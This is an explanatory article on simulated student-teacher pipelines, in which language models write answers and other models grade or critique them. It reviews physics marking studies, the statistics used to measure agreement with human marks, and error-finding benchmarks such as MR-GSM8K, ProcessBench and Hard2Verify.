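# Simulated student-teacher pipelines for evaluating language models

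## What a simulated student-teacher pipeline is and why it is used

In a simulated student-teacher pipeline, one large language model (a program, such as GPT-4, that generates text in reply to a prompt), called the student model, writes answers that stand in for student work. A teacher model then grades, corrects or tutors. The same model can fill both roles in separate conversations. Researchers build these pipelines when real student work is missing, private or too expensive to collect. They usually check the teacher model against the human mark, the grade a human marker gives the same answer.

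### One answer from start to finish

Mok, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Using AI Large Language Models for Grading in Education*, built such a pipeline from 30 undergraduate physics questions at University College London. One question, worth 14 marks, asks for the electric field at a distance d above one end of a straight line of charge of length L. The charge lies to one side of that point, so the field has a sideways component as well as a vertical one. GPT-4, the student model, wrongly assumed that the sideways component cancels to zero and gave only the vertical one. Its vertical component was correct, though it wrote the factor 1/4π in decimal form, as 0.141 divided by the square root of π.

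The researchers gave this answer to several teacher models, described it in the prompt as a student's work, and asked for a grade. They began with blind grading, in which the teacher model had no mark scheme (a list of the steps that earn marks, with a sample solution). GPT-4 gave 13 out of 14, GPT-4o gave 11 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 13. GPT-4's comment described the final expression as correct.

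Claude and GPT-4 then marked the answer again with the mark scheme, which allots five of the 14 marks to the sideways component. The answer omits that component, so it can earn at most nine under the scheme. Claude still gave it 11, deducting only one mark for the omission. GPT-4's mark dropped to 4, which is arguably too low because it withheld the marks for evaluating the vertical component, which was correct. Four graduate students also marked every answer against the same scheme, and the mean of their marks served as the human mark.

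In symbols, the steps are these:

1. A question q goes to the student model, which returns an answer s.
2. The teacher model reads q and s, plus the mark scheme if the design includes one, and returns a grade g, usually with a comment.
3. A human marker reads the same q and s and gives the human mark h.
4. The researcher compares g with h over many answers. Where g is higher than h, the teacher model has over-marked.

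Mok and colleagues collected three answers to each question, 90 in all, and had each teacher model grade every answer five times (three for GPT-4), because a model can give a different grade for the same prompt on each run. In a tutoring pipeline, the teacher's comment also goes back to the student model, which writes a revised answer s′, and the exchange can continue. In the evaluation of the tutoring system *DeepTutor* (2026), a session runs for up to 30 student turns.

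### What the pipeline can evaluate

Most studies use the pipeline to evaluate the teacher model's grading. This requires a set of answers and a human mark for each, and the human marks are the expensive part. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) used the full design at scale in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*. Five student models answered questions from a flashcard collection that German medical students use for revision. Ten physicians divided up 3,800 of the questions and judged the five answers to each as correct or incorrect, or abstained. Nine teacher models then judged the same 19,000 answers under the same criteria.

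Some designs leave out the human marker. In the *DeepTutor* evaluation, Gemini-3-Flash plays the student and also powers every tutor under comparison, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores the transcripts. Such a design can rank tutors by the judge model's preferences, but the ranking is only as reliable as the judge's agreement with people, which researchers have to establish separately. A revised answer s′ shows that the advice changed the student model's response. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* that claims about learning require evidence from real learners. Of the 88 tutoring studies they surveyed, 14 used simulated students.

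The same pipeline can instead evaluate the student model. Human marks are enough to measure how often its answers are right. The physicians' acceptance rates ranged from 17.8% for Gemma 3 4B, a small model, to 66.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. To learn whether the model answers like a student, the researcher needs real students' answers to the same questions. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) holds back part of the record of each of 60 real learners and checks the simulator against it. In chess, for example, it counts how often the simulator picks the move the player made.

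Finally, a pipeline can evaluate a question or a lesson. An examiner can give a new question to student models of varied strength and estimate its difficulty from the share that fail; *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026) lists this piloting of new items among the uses of synthetic student data. This requires student models with a believable spread of ability, and real students' results on at least some of the questions to calibrate the estimate. The German medical data suggest that failure rates may reflect difficulty, since Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 75.9% of the questions that physicians rated easiest and 47.3% of those they rated hardest. But the physicians agreed poorly with one another about difficulty, and neither their ratings nor the model's scores show how hard students find the questions.

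Testing lessons was an early use of simulated students, decades before language models. In *Two pseudo-students* (1991), VanLehn observed that designers rarely test draft teaching material before release, partly because they must settle every small detail before a trial can start. He proposed testing it on machine-learning programs. In 1994, VanLehn, Stellan Ohlsson and Rolf Nason proposed that teachers could practise on simulated students, real students could learn alongside them, and designers could test instruction on them. Koedinger, Matsuda and colleagues later used a simulated learner called SimStudent both to test instruction and as a pupil for real students to teach (*Methods for Evaluating Simulated Learners*).

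Many of the early programs ran on explicit rules, so a researcher could trace a wrong answer to a missing or faulty rule, but somebody had to anticipate and catalogue the errors by hand. A language model can answer nearly any question in fluent prose without hand-built rules, but it contains no explicit specification of what the simulated student is supposed to know. Validation was weak even in the earlier period. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla, 2025) cites a review of work from 2010 to 2019 in which almost half of the studies included no formal validation of their simulated learners.

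### Why researchers use models in place of students

Mok and colleagues say they used answers from GPT-4 instead of students' exam scripts because using the scripts for research requires the students' consent. They also tried converting handwritten scripts to text by machine, but judged this too unreliable for grading real papers because even the best of three models garbled formulae, though it got most of the words right. The student model's answers are already typeset, so they don't need to be converted.

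Privacy restricts the sharing of student data after it is collected. *Training data generation for context-dependent rubric-based short answer grading* (2026) says that students' right to privacy limits the data available for its task, and that existing collections often cover one subject, contain only correct answers or lack grading criteria. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, add that studies across many sites are expensive and that participants do not drop out at random.

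Student data is hardest to collect when a study needs many responses from the same person. Yang and colleagues estimate that gathering enough records per person takes months to years. In the collection of learners' English essays they use, the median learner wrote three.

Simulated students would have other advantages even if real students' work were free. A researcher can repeat or rewind a simulated session. For example, they can give the student model one hint, note the result, then restore the earlier state and give a different hint, whereas a real student cannot forget the first one. A fixed set of answers can also go to any number of graders. Philipp and colleagues had nine teacher models judge identical text, so they could compare a model's verdict on its own answers with other models' verdicts on those answers. This comparison is used to look for self-preference, a grader's tendency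 to score its own output higher than its quality warrants. Many graders could judge real students' answers too, but those answers can't reveal self-preference because none of the graders wrote them.

### Where the mistakes come from

A test of grading must include wrong answers, because a teacher model that gives everything full marks would grade a set of perfect answers correctly. Wrong answers have become harder to get from models as they have improved. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes models' performance on high-school mathematics as near-perfect. Researchers have found several ways to get imperfect answers, and each makes an assumption about students.

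- Repeated sampling. Language models choose words partly at random, so one question put twice yields two different answers. Mok and colleagues relied on this, and their prompt even addressed the student model as "a top professor of physics", so its errors were genuine failures. The assumption is that a capable model's stray slips look like something a student would write.
- Weaker or older models. Kortemeyer (2023), in *Can an AI-tool grade assignments in an introductory physics course?*, took most of his solutions from releases before GPT-4 in order to have plausible wrong ones. This supposes that a model short of capability fails where a student short of knowledge would.
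- Role prompts. Philipp and colleagues told their student models that they were sitting a time-critical, high-stakes medical examination. Other researchers specify a skill level or an exam grade. A role prompt for a weak student works only if the model can keep what it knows out of its answer, and Yuan and colleagues doubt that it can.
- Deliberately inserted errors. For *Semantic Grading of Written Answers in Low-Resource Language Bangla* (2026), one model wrote good, partial, plausible-but-wrong and bad answers to each question, and a different model scored them. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* goes further: a calculation over the student's assumed knowledge decides whether the answer fails and which piece of knowledge broke, and the language model only words the explanation. Both methods take it that the designer knows which mistakes students make and how often.
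- Imitation of real scripts. *Training data generation for context-dependent rubric-based short answer grading* measures linguistic and semantic features of a reference dataset and keeps the synthetic answers that come closest. Whether answers that match on those features also match in their errors is the thing it has to assume.
- Training on student data. Yang and colleagues train a base simulator on the pooled records of many learners and then adapt a copy to each individual. For chess they had 1,000 training records per player at the second stage; for English writing they had 73. The method presumes that such records suffice to predict the same person on new material.

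Studies often combine these methods. Mao and colleagues generated 224 answers using models of three strengths and varied randomness settings, with every model prompted to write as a student. Expert markers placed 30% of the answers in the low band, 45% in the middle and 25% in the high band, compared with 26%, 43% and 30% for a matching set of real scripts. So a pipeline can reproduce the spread of scores fairly well, but it can still get the kinds of mistakes wrong, which is the main doubt about how closely simulated students resemble real ones.

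### How to measure agreement with human marks

Suppose five answers, each out of 10, receive these marks:

| Answer | Human mark h | Teacher grade g | g − h |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | +4 |
| B | 3 | 6 | +3 |
| C | 5 | 8 | +3 |
| D | 7 | 9 | +2 |
| E | 9 | 10 | +1 |

The statistic that studies quote most readily is the correlation coefficient r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points (h, g) follow a straight line. With h̄ and ḡ for the two means,

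r = Σ(h − h̄)(g − ḡ) / √[Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(g − ḡ)²].

Here r is 26 / √(40 × 17.2), or 0.99, which is almost perfect. The teacher model ranks the answers in the same order as the human marker, but it grades every answer too high. With a pass mark of 5, the human marker fails two of the five students, while the teacher model passes all five.

The correlation does not show this because adding the same amount to every grade, or halving every grade, leaves r unchanged. The fitted line g = a + bh does show it. Its slope b is 26/40 = 0.65 and its intercept a is 7.6 − 0.65 × 5 = 4.35, whereas perfect agreement would give a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. A high intercept with a shallow slope indicates a grader that is generous to weak answers and roughly fair to strong ones. Mean absolute error, the average size of g − h with the sign ignored, is 2.6 marks. A teacher model that was 2.6 marks too harsh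 throughout would have the same mean absolute error, so the signed average (the bias, +2.6 here) should be reported with it. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), a study of two computer-science exams, reports both because the sign shows whether students gain or lose.

A high r is better than a low r even when the fitted line is far from equality between the model's grades and the human ones. If the line holds for new answers, it can be inverted to correct the model's grades. Here, (g − 4.35)/0.65 brings all five grades to within two-thirds of a mark of the human ones. But fitting the line requires human marks, and a line fitted on model-written answers may not hold for students' answers. Rescaling also cannot fix a teacher model that ranks the answers in the wrong order.

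Raw percentage agreement can be similarly misleading for right-or-wrong verdicts. The ten physicians accepted only 13.6% of Gemma 3 4B's answers on the 200 questions they all judged, so a teacher model that rejected everything would agree with them 86.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, so that model would score zero. The formula is (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance.

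Human marks are not a perfect standard either. Mok and colleagues warn that their comparison shows only how the models differ from people, who may be wrong. Philipp and colleagues measured how well ten physicians agreed by comparing each one with the consensus of the other nine, and found an average kappa of 0.709. Their best teacher model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 against the consensus of all ten.

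## Physics marking studies that used model-written solutions

A physics derivation earns marks step by step, so a teacher model has to follow the working as well as check the final number. Three linked studies tested whether models could do this on model-written solutions. Kortemeyer used one problem in 2023, Mok and colleagues used 30 in 2024, and a later team in Mok's London department tested newer models on part of that set. The graders in the two older studies are long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest, but the methodological problems those studies encountered remain.

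### One circuit problem

In Kortemeyer's problem, a 100-millifarad capacitor charged to 5 volts discharges through a 10-ohm resistor, and the solver must find when the current falls to half its initial value. The current decays as e^(−t/RC), so the answer is RC ln 2, or about 0.693 seconds. The voltage doesn't affect the answer, but a solver may be tempted to use it in unnecessary arithmetic.

GPT-4 wrote five solutions, and two versions of GPT-3.5 wrote the other 20. GPT-4 then graded all 25. It could not process that much text at once, so Kortemeyer gave it random batches of five in 75 separate conversations, and it graded each solution about 15 times. It gave 0 to 4 points each for the argument, the symbolic work, the numerical result and straightforwardness. The numerical result counted for 40% of the total and the other three for 20% each. Kortemeyer marked the solutions himself on the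 same criteria.

GPT-4's average totals followed his marks closely, with an R² of about 0.83, meaning that a straight-line fit to one set of marks accounts for about 83% of the variation in the other. But the totals were almost 0.9 points higher than his on average, on a scale that goes up to 4. Agreement was best on solutions that were clearly right or clearly wrong, and weaker on those where partial credit was possible.

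Because the scores were averaged over rounds, a teacher who ran the grader once would probably see weaker agreement than 0.83. On 18 of the 25 solutions, the numerical score had a standard deviation of more than one point between rounds, and eight of those 18 had the correct number. Repeating the grading also does not catch an error that the grader makes every time. Solution 12 gives the capacitance as 100 microfarads instead of 100 millifarads but still arrives at 0.693 seconds, and GPT-4 gave it full marks on every criterion in every round.

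Kortemeyer considered GPT-4 a suitable grader because he judged all its solutions to the problem correct, but the third sets up the correct product and then wrongly gives the result as 0.693 milliseconds. In a separate trial, he asked GPT-4 to find the mistake in one of the GPT-3.5 solutions. It correctly identified a capacitance that should have cancelled, but then calculated the corrected answer as 6.93 seconds, which is ten times too long.

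He concluded that GPT-4 could pre-sort scripts for human graders but should not mark an exam alone. He conceded that the samples were arguably "setting up GPT to grade itself" and called for a follow-up with real student work. The published version, *Toward AI grading of student problem solutions in introductory physics* (2023), added a step for scanning handwritten solutions and reached an R² of 0.84, but its dataset was still synthetic.

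### Thirty problems, with and without a mark scheme

Mok and colleagues took all their solutions from GPT-4, but their design improved on Kortemeyer's. Four graduate students, rather than one author, supplied the human marks. Four teacher models graded the solutions instead of one, so three of the models had not written the answers they graded.

The table gives the line that best predicts each teacher model's grade from the human mark x, with both in percent. The last column shows the grade each line predicts for an answer that the human markers gave 40%.

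| Teacher model | Blind | With mark scheme | Predicted grade for a 40% answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30x + 68 (r = 0.64) | 0.45x + 55 (r = 0.77) | 80 blind, 73 with scheme |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.37x + 62 (r = 0.58) | 0.50x + 52 (r = 0.67) | 77 blind, 72 with scheme |
| GPT-4o | 0.37x + 60 (r = 0.72) | 0.64x + 38 (r = 0.79) | 75 blind, 64 with scheme |
| GPT-4 | 0.56x + 42 (r = 0.75) | 0.92x + 7 (r = 0.80) | 64 blind, 44 with scheme |

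All four models gave weak answers far too many marks when they graded without the mark scheme. The scheme helped all four, but only GPT-4's marks came close to the human scale. GPT-4's correlation with the human marks rose only slightly, from 0.75 to 0.80, so the scheme mostly corrected its leniency and did much less to improve its judgement of which answers were better.

The electric-field answer that earned 11 to 13 marks out of 14 in blind grading gives an idea of where the leniency comes from. The full field is

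E = (λ / 4πε₀d) × [(−1 + d/√(d² + L²)) x̂ + (L/√(d² + L²)) ẑ],

where λ is the charge per unit length, x̂ points along the line of charge and ẑ points away from it. GPT-4's solution has the ẑ term and lacks the x̂ term. At a distance d equal to the line's length L, the missing component is 41% as large as the one the solution gives. At ten times that distance it is only 5%. So the solution passes the usual sanity check, which is that a line of charge should look like a single point of charge from far away, and GPT-4 praised exactly this step when it graded the answer. The comments from GPT-4o and Claude likewise approved the integration. A grader who checks whether each visible step follows will find little wrong, because the mistake is a step that isn't there.

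Claude has a mark scheme that includes the step missing from this answer, but does not apply it fully. Its itemised marks add up to 11 out of 11. It then deducts three marks and reports a total of 11 out of 14, which makes sense only as 14 minus 3. The itemised list omits the scheme's marks for the sideways component.

With the mark scheme, GPT-4 tended to mark too low instead. In one problem, a mass m hangs from a rope wound round a disk of mass M, and the correct acceleration is mg/(m + M/2). The student model's solution gave 2 × [mgM/(M + 2m)]/M, which simplifies to the same expression. Its tension and angular acceleration were also correct but unsimplified. GPT-4 marked the final expressions as incorrect and awarded 2 marks out of 7, although the prompt told it to accept equivalent expressions. Its near-perfect line is therefore partly an average of marks that were too high and too low.

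Mok and colleagues also tried correcting GPT-4's grades by inverting the fitted line. Dividing by the slope of 0.56 nearly doubles every deviation from the line, and dividing by Claude's blind slope of 0.30 would more than triple it. Some corrected grades fell below 0 or rose above 100, and the researchers decided against rescaling.

### Whether a model can grade what it cannot solve

Mok and colleagues asked whether models, like human markers, grade badly when they don't understand a problem and have no mark scheme. GPT-4 wrote all the solutions, so the human mark on each one also measures how well GPT-4 solved the problem. They plotted GPT-4's grading error, g − h, against the human mark h. In blind grading, the error shrank as the solutions improved. With the mark scheme, this trend almost vanished. They took this as some evidence that the ability to grade a problem depends on the ability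 to solve it, and that a mark scheme makes up for not being able to solve it.

They also saw the flaw in the argument, which is that the plot would look the same if GPT-4 gave high marks to everything, since its error would be large on bad solutions and small on good ones. If g = a + bh, then g − h = a − (1 − b)h. Putting in the blind values for GPT-4 gives 42 − 0.44h, which is the line they report. The plot is the earlier fit with h subtracted, so it adds no information, and any grader whose slope is below 1 will show the same trend.

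Results from the other three teacher models suggest that leniency is the more likely explanation. Subtracting h from their blind lines gives slopes of −0.70 for Claude and −0.63 for both Gemini and GPT-4o, which are steeper than GPT-4's −0.44. These models didn't write the solutions, so the human mark does not measure their own success at solving the problems. The ability account could still hold if the problems GPT-4 failed to solve were also too hard for the other models, but nobody measured that here.

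The researchers proposed a test of whether GPT-4's marking errors depend on its ability to solve the problem or come from general leniency. Other models would write solutions to the same problems, and the analysis would focus on cases where GPT-4 had solved a problem well and another model had solved it badly. If ability is what matters, GPT-4 should recognise the bad solution and mark it with little error. If GPT-4 is simply lenient, it will give the bad solution too many marks even though it can solve the problem. Self-grading provides few such cases, because a model's bad solutions are mostly to problems it can't solve.

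GPT-4 graded its own solutions, and its marks were closer to the human marks than any other grader's. If GPT-4 strongly favored its own work, we would expect the opposite. It may still have some self-preference, because it could be a stricter grader that was more lenient with its own solutions than it would have been with others. Only controlled tests in which the same grader also marks other models' answers can show whether this is the case.

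If solving a problem helps a model grade it, one remedy is to have the teacher model solve the problem first. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed this for mathematics and reasoning questions. The model answers the question independently, then uses its answer as a reference while grading. The risk is that the reference will be wrong.

### Newer graders on an older model's answers

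The third study, by Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, cut the 30 problems to 18 for the grading stage. The researchers chose GPT-4o from six candidates to write three answers to each problem because its answers varied most in quality. On all 30 problems, it averaged about 85% in classical and quantum mechanics but 56% in electromagnetism, so the graders had correct, partly correct and wrong answers to tell apart.

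In the first round, in March 2025, six teacher models marked the three answers to each problem in a single prompt. They gave higher marks than the human markers in nearly every case. For OpenAI's o1 with the mark scheme, the fitted line was 0.11x + 88, where x is the human mark, so the predicted mark for a worthless answer was 88%. The largest gap occurred when GPT-4o graded its own answers to an electromagnetism problem and exceeded the human marks by 88.9 percentage points.

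The models over-marked mainly in electromagnetism, which Donaldson and colleagues attribute to the models' weak spatial reasoning. The confound from 2024 applies here too. GPT-4o's answers were also worst in electromagnetism, so a uniformly lenient grader would have over-marked most there.

The second round, in January 2026, used newer graders and gave them one answer at a time. The table below includes only grades given with the mark scheme.

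| Teacher model | Answers per prompt | Fitted line | r | Mean absolute error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 0.23x + 79 | 0.71 | 19.1 |
| o3-mini-high | 3 | 0.69x + 31 | 0.84 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 0.76x + 17 | 0.81 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1 | 0.69x + 31 | 0.92 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 1 | 0.90x + 10 | 0.92 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 | 0.96x + 2 | 0.87 | 9.5 |

This is a large improvement, and the blanket leniency is mostly gone. DeepSeek-V3.2's fitted line is closest to equality with the human marks, but Gemini 3.0 Pro has the smaller typical error. DeepSeek marked two of the problems about 31 points below the human markers, and a fitted line averages out such errors.

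It is harder to say how much of the improvement comes from better models, because the prompt format changed at the same time. Donaldson and colleagues switched to grading answers individually because they suspected that batches distort grades in two ways. A good first answer may raise the grades of those after it (a halo effect), and models tend to lose track of material in the middle of a long prompt. Both are plausible, but no model graded these answers in both formats, so the study can't separate the effect of the format from that of the newer models. Running o3-mini-high on single answers, or GPT-5.1 on batches, would have made that possible.

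Two comparisons hint that batching isn't the main cause. GPT-5.1, grading one answer at a time, had almost exactly the same fitted line as o3-mini-high grading three, although with less scatter. In 2024, GPT-4 graded three solutions together and had a fitted line of 0.92x + 7. The grading models differ in both comparisons, and the student models also differ in GPT-4's case, so I would not put much weight on them.

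The researchers also wrote solutions by hand, some perfect and some deliberately containing common student misconceptions. The models that could read images directly were almost never wrong on the perfect scripts. Every model did substantially worse on the flawed scripts and tended to over-mark slightly. In one script, the solver used 0.16 metres for a plate separation of 0.15 metres. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated this as a small numerical slip and gave 4 out of 5, while the human marker gave 1, reasoning that the error invalidated everything after it. Donaldson and colleagues grant that another human marker might have disagreed. When the flaw was unmistakable, as in a relativity solution that was missing a transformation, every model gave the same mark of 7 out of 13.

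Models that scored higher on text-based problems made smaller grading errors on the flawed scripts (r = −0.68). Every model graded the same scripts, so this comparison avoids the circularity of the 2024 plot. But it includes at most five models, and with five points, a correlation of that size would occur by chance about one time in five. Newer models also tend to be better overall, so solving and grading could improve together without one causing the other.

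### What a mark scheme changes

Donaldson and colleagues dropped blind grading after the first round because, they write, reliability was much worse without a mark scheme. In their figures, though, the scheme raised the correlation with human marks for only two of the six models, GPT-4o (from 0.59 to 0.71) and o3-mini-high (from 0.76 to 0.84). The correlation fell for the other four, most sharply for Gemini 1.5 Pro (from 0.63 to 0.26), which the scheme had helped in 2024. The researchers suggest that a scheme can overload some models' prompts, which already held three long derivations. With 18 problems, some of the differences may also be due to chance.

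In a much larger study, *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), five models from late 2025 graded 1,151 answers by GPT-3.5 to school and textbook questions. The models graded blind, then with the official solution, which unlike a full mark scheme does not divide up the marks, and then with a deliberately false solution. The five models' mean grade was off by an average of 12.7% of the available marks in blind grading and 8.3% with the official solution. Individual human markers differed from their own majority verdict by 5.1%.

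Yeadon and colleagues then looked at the answers on which all five models agreed but contradicted the human mark. In blind grading, all five gave full marks to 13 answers that the human markers had given zero. One of these answers left atmospheric pressure out of the force on the bottom of a swimming pool, which made the result almost seven times too small. With the official solution, only two such cases remained. The opposite error, zero for an answer that deserved full marks, rose from nine cases to 12. For example, the models rejected 9.361 yards as the difference between 100 metres and 100 yards because the textbook has 9.4.

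The disk problem from 2024 was therefore not unique to GPT-4. A reference solution makes a grader less likely to accept a wrong answer that looks right, but more likely to reject a right answer that looks different from the reference. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes the same two errors in grading short factual answers.

Yeadon and colleagues made the false solutions by mechanical changes, such as flipping a sign or shifting the result by a factor of ten. When the models marked with these solutions, the error of the mean grade rose to 31.6%, far worse than with no solution, which shows how much they defer to what they are given. This is a problem for teacher models that write their own reference solutions. The reference should help on problems they can solve, but on the rest they may well mark answers against their own mistakes.

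### When the student model stops making mistakes

By late 2025 the best models made almost no mistakes on these problems. GPT-5.1 averaged between 98% and 100% in each of the three subjects, and DeepSeek-V3.2 between 97% and 100%. That makes them poor student models. If answers deserve 98% on average, a grader that always awards full marks has a mean absolute error of two percentage points, which would be lower than that of every grader in the table above. Correlation with the human marks is also uninformative, because those marks hardly vary.

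This is why GPT-4o stayed in the student role while newer models took over the grading. The late-2025 graders were marking a 2024 model's mistakes on problems they could solve almost perfectly themselves. The results give a fair picture of how a strong model marks routine undergraduate work, but little idea of how it would grade problems at the edge of its own ability, which is where blind grading went wrong in 2024. The gap between student and teacher also widens with each new generation of graders, so rising scores on a fixed set of old answers partly reflect a test that has become easier.

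With harder problems, models would make natural mistakes again, at least until newer models solve those too, but the problems would be less like the ones students work on. Planting errors by hand, as in the handwritten scripts, allows a study to keep the same problems, but the mistakes are no longer natural.

### What a few dozen answers can establish

Small studies are good at showing that a failure happens, since one correct answer marked 2 out of 7 proves that a teacher model with a marking scheme can reject correct work. They can also detect an effect as large as Claude's blind intercept of 68 points, which sampling error couldn't plausibly explain. Comparisons that change only the prompt and keep the answers fixed are fairly efficient too, because both sides use equally difficult problems.

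These studies provide much weaker evidence for ranking graders. If the 54 answers in the 2026 study were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation would be about 0.86 to 0.95 for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 0.79 to 0.92 for DeepSeek-V3.2. But the study has three answers to each of 18 problems, so the real uncertainty is larger. Kortemeyer's 25 solutions all answer one problem, so his R² doesn't measure how well GPT-4 would have done on a different one.

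A larger sample of model-written answers also doesn't settle how these graders would treat students' work. Yeadon and colleagues used 1,922 such answers in all, but still regard their results as an upper bound on real-world performance, because a model's solution may be closer to another model's expected answer than a student's would be. Handwriting is a further obstacle, and it was the greatest one in *Grading Assistance for a Handwritten Thermodynamics Exam using Artificial Intelligence* (Kortemeyer, Nöhl and Onishchuk, 2024), which used the scripts of 252 students.

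## Finding and correcting the mistakes in another model's answers

To help a student improve, the teacher model has to find the mistake and respond to it. A mark out of 14 does little to help, and a model that awards a reasonable mark may still be bad at both.

### Four tasks in one short solution

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MR-GSM8K*, include a problem about Trinity, who buys magazines for $72 and sells them at 11/8 of that price. The question asks for her profit. A language model wrote this solution:

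1. The selling price is 11/8 × $72 = $90.
2. The profit is $90 − $72 = $18.

The selling price should be $99, which makes the profit $27. A teacher model could do four different things with this solution.

- Judge it right or wrong. It is wrong, and anyone with an answer key can see that from the final number.
- Find the first wrong step. This is step 1. Step 2 subtracts correctly, but from a wrong number.
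- Name the error. The multiplication is wrong, while the plan of finding the selling price and subtracting the cost is sound. A comment that the student misunderstands profit would be a misdiagnosis.
- Write a useful correction. "The profit is $27" is true but leaves the student nothing to work out. "Your method is right, but what is one eighth of 72?" points to the slip and lets the student fix it.

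GPT-4-Turbo failed at the first task and marked the solution correct. A model can also pass an early task and fail a later one. In another problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags for each of 16 guests because a quarter of them won't come, and the solution adds the fraction 1/4 to the 12 bags. Claude 3 Sonnet found the step with the mistake, but wrote that the student should have subtracted the 1/4 from the number of guests. This again confuses a fraction with a headcount, and a student who followed the advice would get another wrong answer.

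### Turning a solver into a marker

Most mathematics benchmarks have models solve problems and score them only on their final answers. Zeng and colleagues instead gave models finished solutions to mark. They took the problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, and rewrote some to ask for computer code or for a missing input. A small model, MetaMath-7B, wrote all 2,999 solutions, with enough randomness that about half were wrong. Human annotators recorded the first wrong step in each of the 1,571 wrong solutions and the reason for the error.

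The overall score is a weighted sum:

MR-Score = w₁ × max(0, MCC) + w₂ × (share of first wrong steps found) + w₃ × (share found and correctly explained).

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well a model judges whether answers are right or wrong, and is zero for a model that accepts every answer. The published scores imply weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for the three components of the total score. Zeng and colleagues chose these weights partly to widen the differences between models' totals, so the component scores are more informative than the total.

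GPT-4-Turbo did best, with 50.5 out of 100. It rejected 91.8% of the wrong solutions, but found the first wrong step in only 48.8%, and found and explained it in 46.3%. It also rejected 30.5% of the correct solutions. In one case, it objected to 112 − 3x = 85 and called for 3x = 112 − 85, which is equivalent.

The 46.3% is probably too high, because GPT-4-Turbo also judged the explanations and tended to be too lenient. On a set of 1,668 explanations, its verdicts matched the experts' 82% of the time. It accepted 8% more of GPT-4's explanations than the human markers did, and 40% more of those from a fine-tuned Llama 2 model.

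These models are long superseded, but two of the problems are worth knowing about. Some specialised mathematics models scored close to zero because they solved the problem again instead of marking the solution, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could detect an error. Examples in the prompt can also change a model's verdicts substantially. When the researchers added three marked examples, two of them correct solutions, the share of wrong solutions that Claude 3 Haiku rejected fell from 51.7% to 8.1%.

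### Finding the first wrong step

It is unclear how to mark the steps that follow an error, like the correct subtraction in the magazine problem. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by scoring only the location of the first error. The marker returns the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. The 3,400 solutions come from 12 open models in the Qwen and Llama families and cover problems from grade-school to olympiad level.

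The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b),

where a is the share of flawed solutions in which the marker finds the right step and b is the share of sound solutions that it clears. A marker that is good at only one of these gets a low score. On one olympiad-level subset, Llama 3.3 70B cleared 94.1% of the sound solutions but found the error in 31.0% of the flawed ones, for an F1 of 46.7. Averaged over all four subsets, GPT-4o scored 61.9 in 2024 and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 87.9.

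Zheng and colleagues also found many solutions that reach the correct answer by faulty reasoning. The share of solutions with a correct final answer that contained a wrong step was 3.5% in the grade-school subset and 51.8% in the hardest one. Checking the final answer is therefore a poor way to judge whether a solution to a hard problem is sound.

People also struggle to mark these solutions. The annotators had doctoral-level training and could see a reference solution, but the researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because too few annotators agreed. The benchmark keeps only the solutions on which enough experts agreed, so a marker would probably do worse on unfiltered work.

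We can't learn much about frontier models from the newest ProcessBench scores. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.8 for a 14-billion-parameter checker trained for the task. o1-mini still leads the paper's comparison with its 2024 score, but the only other commercial model included is GPT-4o. The GPRM checker reads the rest of the solution before it judges a step. In the paper's tests, this cut the share of cases in which the checker blamed the wrong step from 37.6% to 15.7%, largely because some apparent mistakes are detours that later steps justify. On the grade-school subset alone, the method in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) located between 68% and 81% of first errors, depending on the underlying model, compared with 88.9% for o1-mini.

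*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent and harder test, with results for stronger models. It contains 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Experts spent over 500 hours marking the steps. GPT-5 scored 69.7 at finding the first error and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.5. A specialised checker that had scored 78.3 on ProcessBench scored only 37.3 on this test.

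Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 58.0 to 2.5. Its other published figures imply that it accepted about 98% of the error-free solutions but found the first error in only about 1% of the flawed ones. The blind physics graders were also lenient, though less so, and Pandit and colleagues found that weak markers in general passed nearly every step.

*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on the same solutions. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5. These figures count every step, so they are not comparable with the first-error scores. With Pandit and colleagues' own prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3, compared with 85.8 for GPT-5 a year earlier, so that generation brought no visible progress on this test. Opus 4.6 was usually right when it flagged a step, but it missed 37.5% of the faulty steps. A panel of three copies of a weaker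 open model beat Opus 4.6, mainly because pooling their findings caught more errors.

Telling a model what an error is helps somewhat more than telling it only where the error is. When Wang and colleagues had a model retry solutions that the panel had flagged, it got 76.2% right with a diagnosis and 71.2% with only the step numbers.

### What a set of known errors leaves out

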